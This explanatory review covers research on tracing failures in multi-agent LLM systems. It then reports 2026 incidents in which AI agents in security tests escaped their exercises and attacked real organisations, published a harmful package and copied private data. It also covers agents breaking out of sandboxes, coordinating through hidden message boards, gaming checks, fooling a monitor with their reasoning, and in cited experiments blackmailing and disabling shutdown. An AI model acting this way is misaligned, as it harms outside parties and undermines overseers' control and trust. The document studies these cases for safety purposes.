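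The researchers tested three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names the agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the error. In binary search, it judges which half of the transcript contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step is left.

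The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 percent for identifying the step where it failed. Choosing a step at random in a nine-step run would succeed about 11 percent of the time. Identifying the right agent often doesn't help much, since one agent may act 20 times in a long run. Wang and colleagues report that the leading methods found the right step in about 15 percent of ten-step runs and almost never in runs of nearly 100 steps.

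### Better results in 2026

Newer models have done much better with the same methods than the earlier reasoning models OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. The benchmark's project page had concluded that stronger reasoning models did not solve the problem, which was true of those two. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave all 184 transcripts to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tried five existing methods, including the three from 2025. The methods identified the correct step in 30.4 to 36.4 percent of transcripts. Some of the gain might reflect training data, because the transcripts and answers have been public since 2025.

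*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 33 of 63 short runs (52.4 percent), and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 11 of 28 long runs (39.3 percent). With so few long runs, one more correct answer would have raised the second figure by almost 4 points. On long runs, the commercial models scored 25 to 39 percent and the seven small open models scored at most 11 percent with the same kind of prompt, though Zheng and colleagues describe the commercial models' lead as modest.

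Better methods have also improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues use one model to list the minor errors in a transcript and build a graph of which steps depended on which. A second model then proposes hypothetical corrections near the suspected step and estimates how the outcome would change. With GPT-5, this method reached 47.6 percent accuracy on short runs, compared with 31.8 percent for the best of the three 2025 methods. Most of the improvement came from the graph. Averaged over all the models they tested, adding the hypothetical corrections raised accuracy from 30.1 to 32.7 percent and lengthened the analysis from about half a minute to five minutes. The models also received the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have.

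For long runs, several teams have stopped giving the model the entire transcript at once. *SAFARI* gives it tools for searching and reading parts of the record. Zhang and colleagues have a model summarize each segment, pick out suspicious steps, and retrieve the original text of those steps. The model also retrieves the instructions that led to them, because an agent may have correctly followed a bad instruction.

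They tested this method on 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, where the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook nightly hotel prices for the cost of two nights. Other agents later corrected the budget for food and activities but left the hotel total unchanged. The new method found the right step in 24.1 percent of the runs, compared with 13.2 percent for the best of the five older methods. It named the right role 51.1 percent of the time, but always naming the most common role for each type of task would have been right 40.3 percent of the time.

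Other researchers train a small model for failure attribution. *AgenTracer* reports that one such model beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent. Its developers created the training data, called TracerTraj, by replaying runs with changes and inserting faults. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) used TracerTraj to train and test a model that combines information about each step with information about the agent that took it. This model identified the right agent 81 percent of the time and the right step 63.3 percent. In the same comparison, the AgenTracer model identified the right step only 22.4 percent of the time, so a trained model's high score may not carry over to another team's test.

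| Work | Failed runs | Best accuracy on the step |
|---|---|---|
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | Who&When | 14.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.2% on short runs, 24.1% on long ones |
| Zheng and colleagues | Part of Who&When | 52.4% on short runs, 39.3% on long ones |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj, with labels made by software | 63.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LongRCA Bench | 24.1% |

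The table doesn't support a ranking, because the runs differ in length and difficulty and the researchers produced their answer keys in different ways.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models might contain information that is missing from their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the models' internal activity as they read transcripts with known answers. On short runs, the probe for one model, Qwen 7B, chose the right step 47.6 percent of the time, while the model itself chose it 14.3 percent of the time with the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such models contain more information than their answers show. However, the probe learned from examples which steps annotators tend to mark, and the prompted model did not, so the gap may overstate what the model had worked out on its own.

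### When experts choose different steps

All these scores treat one step as the correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) objects that many failures have several reasonable explanations. For example, if agents search the web for an answer they could have calculated, one expert may call the search a mistake, while another may consider it a sound plan that went wrong later.

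To test this, they hired three experts to read 289 transcripts from 121 systems. Each expert worked alone, marked every step that helped cause the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. A long transcript took about half an hour. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked the remaining 56.1 percent.

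These figures overstate the disagreement about decisive errors, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Suppose three experts all mark step 4, and each also marks two minor mistakes that the others don't. They agree on only one of the seven marked steps, or 14 percent, even though all three identify the same main error.

LongRCA Bench asked 22 graduate students in computer science to choose the single step responsible for each failure. Even with a detailed definition, two annotators who labeled the same run chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time. They agreed on the responsible role 66.1 percent of the time. A method that matches the final labels 24.1 percent of the time is therefore closer to an individual annotator's performance than it first appears.

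In and colleagues therefore ask a model to analyze each failure several times, then rank the steps by how often it picks them. They compare this ranking with one based on the number of experts who marked each step, where a score of 1 means a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Taking one answer from each of three different models worked better than taking three from the same model, scoring up to 0.82 on short runs and 0.50 on long ones.

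In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, not the models' abilities, were mainly responsible for the poor results, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The two kinds of score aren't comparable, because a model can get partial credit when it ranks the steps but not when it names only one step and gets it wrong. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that correcting the top-ranked step would have made the task succeed.

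The main argument for a single label is that a developer with time for only one change needs to know where to make it. Wang and colleagues call the decisive error the "most actionable point" for repair. A strict definition can also settle some disagreements. In the example about sales figures, Zhang and colleagues' rules would select the planner's instruction, because the error was already there and the searcher followed the instruction without correcting it. When their annotators disagreed, two experts reviewed the evidence. The final quality check removed 60 of 1,200 runs because the cause remained ambiguous or the label was unsound.

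Such rules work when people agree on what each agent should have done, but people can't use them to judge whether searching the web was a reasonable plan. Researchers also differ on which step to mark. Some mark the earliest decisive error, while others mark the point at which failure became inevitable or the first visible sign of trouble. These could easily be three different steps in the same run. For repair, a short ranked list with reasons is probably more useful than a single label, though a single label makes methods easier to compare.

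### Reading a transcript or rerunning it

Most of these methods define a cause by what would happen after a correction, but instead of making the correction, a model or human annotator reads the transcript and judges what would have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this cannot distinguish a step that caused a failure from one that only accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to its state partway through the run, change only the suspected part of its history and let it continue. An investigator who can't do this for every case should at least test the transcript-based method on cases that others have rerun this way.

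Experiments like these can reveal causes that a reader would probably miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite one in which Chen and colleagues took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The models were then 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it explicitly. In another, ChainSWE, coding agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started from clean code but 36.5 percent when they inherited code left by earlier repairs. An investigator reading only the later transcripts might blame the agent for errors that were already in the code.

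One rerun is rarely enough, because a model may act differently each time. Suppose an investigator corrects step 12 and restarts the run from there 20 times (a technique called resampling), and 14 of the runs succeed. If 9 of 20 runs from the same point succeed without the correction, the correction may have helped, but chance could explain the difference. Without the uncorrected runs for comparison, step 12 would look much more important than it was.

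The restored system also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 situations and restored five copies of each. The copies of each situation always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files omitted the current position in the random-number sequence that determined when tools failed. Restoring that position made the copies match the original run in all 24 situations.

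None of these differences changed whether the task succeeded, and the experiment used a fixed set of actions instead of an AI model, so it doesn't show that earlier studies reached wrong conclusions. But an investigator who only compared the copies with one another would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company runs, in which case investigators can only compare success rates over many attempts.

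*Who&When Pro* avoids having to guess the cause of a failure by starting with successful runs. It replays the beginning of a run exactly, inserts one error and keeps the result if the run fails. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps, and each has one deliberate error. A method could do well on them and still do poorly on a long failure caused by several ordinary mistakes together.

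### Counting kinds of failure

Researchers can also sort failures by type and count them, instead of finding the step that caused each one. The best-known example is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from 2025. Researchers read 150 transcripts and identified 14 types of failure in three categories: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. In one type, an agent withholds information that another agent needs. The researchers then used a language model to label about 1,600 transcripts. In an early version of the study, about 42 percent of failures were in design, 37 percent in coordination and 21 percent in checking.

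Three annotators separately labeled 15 transcripts and reached an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is much higher than the agreement on decisive errors, probably because recognizing kinds of mistake is easier than deciding which mistake ruined the task. A transcript can have several labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also allows several labels, because the causes of a failure often interact.

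The counts don't show how many failed runs each type of failure caused. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, the MAST paper noted that checking failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". Improving the checker might therefore prevent far fewer than 21 percent of failed runs.

The totals also depend on which systems and tasks the researchers chose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrate this with ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents. The benchmark's designers put the attack in responses from outside services in 84.6 percent of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify, so the fact that these responses carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks does not show that outside services are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behavior it aimed to produce, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether outside services were riskier than local files.

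MAST's creators also tried to repair the systems they tested, and their design changes improved results by 9.4 and 15.6 percent, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp. These experiments are better evidence about causes than the counts, because the researchers ran the systems again after changing them. But the experiments can't show which of the 14 types of failure the changes prevented, since a new design affects many steps at once.

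## Anthropic's 2026 agent incidents: two diagnoses of the same events

Researchers who rerun an AI agent's transcript with one step changed usually want to know why a task failed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used this technique to find out why several Claude models had broken into real organizations' computers during security tests. It had published an explanation within a week of finding the first incidents, but withdrew part of it six weeks later.

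The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Developers run them before a release to learn how dangerous a model could be, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. An outside company, Irregular, built these exercises. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it could attack. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have internet access, and neither company noticed.

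| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models | It chose a plan that relied on a public software library | Published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |
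| Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded and altered the real company's user records |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outside organization's system and read one person's details |

### From July to September

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covered the first three cases in the table. It described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is the model itself behaving in ways its developers don't want. According to the report, Claude believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems it found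 were part of the exercise, since such exercises often include realistic details. The report called Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package less than ideal. It described the research model's behavior as somewhat reassuring, because that model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own after recognizing a real company.

Irregular gave a narrower explanation. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, it said that a fictional company name in the exercises happened to match a real web domain. The match helps explain why Opus 4.7 chose its target, but not why the other models left the exercise.

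Anthropic's diagnosis changed in stages. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) described an operational security failure and two alignment problems. Anthropic's full assessment, published on September 9, named these problems biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also criticized its July report, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

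### A search that missed a case

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached another company's systems. Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and identified three incidents by the next day. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found a set that the search had missed, which contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

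Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, but the sample is small. A search that misses three incidents in ten would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

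### What Mythos 5 wrote

Anthropic's main method was to read each model's actions alongside its chain of thought. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and reached the real internet at about the thirtieth. Soon afterwards it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated. It took the date, 2026, as evidence that someone had staged the environment. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors. In its reasoning, it treated what it saw as part of the simulation at 72 percent of its actions and did not address whether it was real at 27 percent. It clearly identified something as real only three times.

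In July, Anthropic had read this as a sincere mistake. To check, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output it had received after each action, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 percent of these outputs to be signs of a real system. The gap between the model's own judgments and those of a separate copy was smaller for the research model. While it was debating whether the internet was real, it counted 31 percent of the evidence as suggesting that it was, compared with 66 percent for a separate copy.

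This comparison is a little unfair to the original models because only they had been told that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably want stronger evidence than the copies. Suppose the instructions justify only a 5 percent chance that the internet is real, and each clue is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One clue raises the chance to 17 percent, two to 46 percent and three to 77 percent. In practice, reaching 77 percent would take more than three clues, because clues overlap and test designers imitate real systems. But Mythos 5 kept encountering such clues for well over a thousand actions, and its stated view hardly changed.

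### Editing the evidence

The researchers used resampling to test whether the stated belief affected what the models did. They edited the previous output to make the internet look more real or more fake, then restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package. With the more realistic output, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. It went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns either way.

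This is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If a sincere belief in the simulation had allowed the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack rarer. Certainty that the host was real did make a difference. When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

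Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. Its chain of thought already described the company as real, so more proof of that changed little.

| What researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

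Most of the remaining actions after the notice only read data. Opus 4.7's error was about permission, because it assumed that a company with the right name that it could reach from the exercise must have agreed to take part. In reruns of key moments, it questioned this assumption only 1.5 percent of the time.

The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be unusual. Researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognized a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in 5.5 percent of reruns. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, so recognizing the company mattered but was rarely enough to make it stop.

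Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would eventually have stopped anyway, because ten-action reruns can't distinguish between two possibilities. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time and within 400 about 90 percent of the time. If instead each copy kept the same disposition for every decision, most copies might never have stopped.

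The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model always backed off. A neutral opening produced a rate of 14 percent, so interrupting the model's reasoning may itself have had some effect.

All these reruns began partway through an attack, and in the longer ones another Claude model invented the outside systems' replies. The reruns are good evidence of what would have changed the models' next few actions, but weaker evidence of what the models would have done from the beginning under different conditions.

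### Asking the model to explain itself

The researchers also paused the transcripts and asked the models questions that were not part of the tests. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

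Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when researchers said that the answer was a private note (27 percent) than in ordinary answers (13 percent). When they asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. After the researchers pointed out that it was proceeding anyway, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

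Opus 4.7 was easier to persuade. In 75 percent of its answers it said it had permission, but when researchers asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had none. The follow-up strongly suggests the answer, so the concession doesn't show that Opus 4.7 knew during the attack that it lacked permission. Anthropic acknowledges that the wording of its questions affected the replies.

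Because these explanations were unreliable, the researchers also examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. One tool turns activations into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. A second tool found activity associated with words such as "probably" at 11.6 percent of positions in passages about the simulation and 8.2 percent in comparable text.

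The first tool can produce false descriptions. Its output sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description could just be a summary of the text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive by themselves, which seems right.

More surprisingly, Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Both come from the model whose account is in question. The resampling results are more convincing because they compare what the model did under different conditions, and Anthropic itself has the most confidence in such comparisons.

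A model's explanation can mislead an automated monitor as well as people. Anthropic tested a monitor that uses another Claude model to review transcripts after the fact for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because, after reading the chain of thought, it concluded that nothing was real. When researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50 percent. The reverse happened with the research model, whose incident the monitor noticed only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. A monitor would therefore miss different cases depending on whether it ignored the reasoning or accepted it as true.

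### Recreating the situation

To see how often models behave this way from the start, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a fault in its setup, so that models could get the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 percent and 33 percent of runs.

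These percentages don't predict how often the models would do harm in normal use. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model wrote that the situation was fake in some way, which this time was true. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that correctly detects a simulation from one that talks itself into believing it is in one.

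In another set of simulated tasks, in software and data engineering, a model could not finish without probing its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, or breaking out of it. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none, so the behavior also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all of Anthropic's other released models in every scenario, but its chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 on these tasks, at 70 percent.

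### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for a cause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and found mild biased reasoning there. In the most common form, the model broke a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. If training had been rewarding this habit, it should have become more frequent, but it fell from 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training attempts early on to 2.0 percent late in training.

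A more specific form resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025 percent of its attempts, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its environment was a simulation. In one attempt, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission. These attempts were concentrated in a group of tasks that required the model to operate websites or applications, and a flaw in some of those tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. The environments really were simulated, so training may have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. Anthropic raises this possibility but hasn't shown that this learned assumption caused the incident.

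There is better evidence about the training tasks Anthropic left out. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of some tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. It trained another version without them, and released that one because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

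In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. Biased reasoning then averaged about 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 5.2 at the checkpoint and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This shows that such training can reduce the behavior. But the researchers used more tasks than the rejected version had contained, and the scores came from simulations, so the result doesn't show that the rejected version would not have interfered with the real internet.

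Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task. In research described on August 31, it trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments it had found to be open to cheating. The model attacked simulated outside systems more readily than Anthropic's released models did. This is evidence that such training can produce this behavior, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic reported no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

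### Whether the diagnoses conflict

Both diagnoses identify conditions that pass the counterfactual test. Sealing off the exercises would have prevented any harm to outside organizations, whatever the models believed. The open connection would have led to little damage if the models had stopped when they found evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's experiments are also relevant to several other conditions.

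| Condition | Evidence about changing it |
|---|---|
| The internet connection was open | Closing it would have put outside systems out of reach |
| Nobody had set limits on targets | A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns |
| The research model had no approved way to give up | Given one, it quit within four turns of losing its target in every rerun |
| No live monitor could stop a run | Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch this behavior |
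| The models judged the situation badly | Newer models did severe harm in about a third of simulated runs, against 82 percent for Mythos 5 |

The reminder worked that well only when it was the latest message. When Mythos 5 had taken three more turns after reading it, the model stopped in only 40 percent of reruns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues partly because it has already been continuing. So a limit stated once, at the start of a run lasting ten hours or more, might have helped less than one would expect from the 90 percent result.

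The two accounts conflict about what the models believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, written after the September assessment, still said, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." It is fair to say that the environment misled the model by accident, but Anthropic had just stopped claiming that the model believed it, at least for Mythos 5.

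The two diagnoses also differ in emphasis, which affects which repairs seem sufficient. A separate incident is relevant because it involved no misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran another capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

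Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. The model could therefore act this way without a mistaken connection. In August, UK AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", so a sincere mistake remained possible in this incident too.

Isolation is the more dependable fix for a security test, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default. But isolation can't protect people from an agent that needs the internet for its ordinary work. Better judgment would help in both settings but is less dependable, as the newer models' results show. The practices Anthropic described on August 31 combine several safeguards. Before each evaluation, testers should verify that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, and they should monitor every run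 live. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false.

### Mistake or knowing misbehavior

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of investigation model forensics. The post defines a bad action as a mistake if the AI system caused harm without realizing it, and as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. Suppose a model deletes code that monitors its actions. If it was only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that asks a person to approve destructive commands should prevent a repeat, but if it was trying to escape oversight, it would probably find a way around the filter.

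The post lists ten alarming behaviors for which investigators later found more benign explanations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86 percent of trials. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals cut the rate to 18 percent. Models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems were confused about which instruction took priority, and they stopped disabling it once the researchers made the priority clear. Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results to replace defamatory stories about Anthropic because it thought the stories were an attempt to manipulate it.

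These cases are a good reason not to infer a motive from an action alone, but "benign" is a broad label. One of the ten involves Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, whose overly aggressive actions the post attributes to an excessive drive to complete the user's goals. Anthropic's September assessment describes much the same motive but classifies it as misalignment, citing reckless actions by Mythos Preview as an earlier instance of the problem it found in the incidents.

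A case study of Kimi K2 Thinking, an AI model, shows how investigators can test an explanation by testing its predictions. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13 percent of runs, Kimi used a workaround that broke its instructions instead of fixing the errors, and its chain of thought often mentioned how much work fixing them would take.

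Kimi used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers concluded that the workaround was intentional. They then let Kimi choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. They expected a model that was hiding something to prefer a narrow review, but Kimi did not tend to prefer one. They described the behavior as real laziness without substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that Kimi might have recognized the test or misunderstood it.

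In another experiment, Kimi copied answers from the test questions into its solution. When researchers had it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped copying, which suggested poor judgment more than deliberate cheating.

The Claude incidents were neither clearly knowing misbehavior nor clearly simple mistakes. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, which counts against knowing misbehavior. But Mythos 5 went ahead just as often in reruns where it had written that its target might be real, so calling its behavior a simple mistake is too generous. It had reason to doubt that it was in a simulation and never systematically tested whether it was. Opus 4.7's behavior was closer to a mistake, though a careless one, since it knew the company was real and never checked whether it had permission.

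Investigators can run such tests only if they have records they can replay. A developer must at least keep the full message history and copies of the files as they stood during the run, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Even that may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, because those services will have changed. Anthropic had this problem with its own transcripts. Investigators also need a readable chain of thought, even if they don't trust it. A monitor that could answer any yes-or-no question correctly would not replace it, because the written reasoning helps investigators think of questions to ask.

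### The October report and METR

A month after the September assessment, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

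In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). In September, Anthropic thought the behavior in the hacking incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The October cases don't refute that, because they were much less serious. But some came from the company's own internal use, so Claude's habit of working around restrictions was not limited to hacking exercises. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

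The organizations that Claude broke into cannot rerun the models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so others could build on its analysis, but in July it said it could not yet release more without endangering the affected organizations. In September it signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

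*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, gives METR's views on a related subject. It is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, without the access that METR received for the incidents. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. As of early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published findings on the incidents themselves.

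## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what outside investigators could establish

Before METR signed its agreement with Anthropic, it spent part of the summer examining a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into a piece of software by using a particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. Some of their tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to pass the test. They reached part of its production systems and copied private data. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

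### Nine days to identify the attacker

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI. Its servers recorded the agents' actions but not the model running them. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company didn't know which model it was, or whether the attackers rented it or ran a freely available one.

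OpenAI had the records needed to answer this. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with a third company, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face also said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

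That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. It had taken nine days from the start of the break-in to make the connection, and this was partly luck, because the July 19 alert concerned activity that, according to OpenAI, did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

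Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run could continue. On July 4 heavy activity by agents crashed an internal service, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other.

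OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it expanded that system after the incident, so this is little evidence of whether the system would catch a different breach.

### The terms of the inquiry

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in late July and August. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board.

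They could answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in use inside the company or intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last one and also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The review left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems that continued until July 19. The investigators also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

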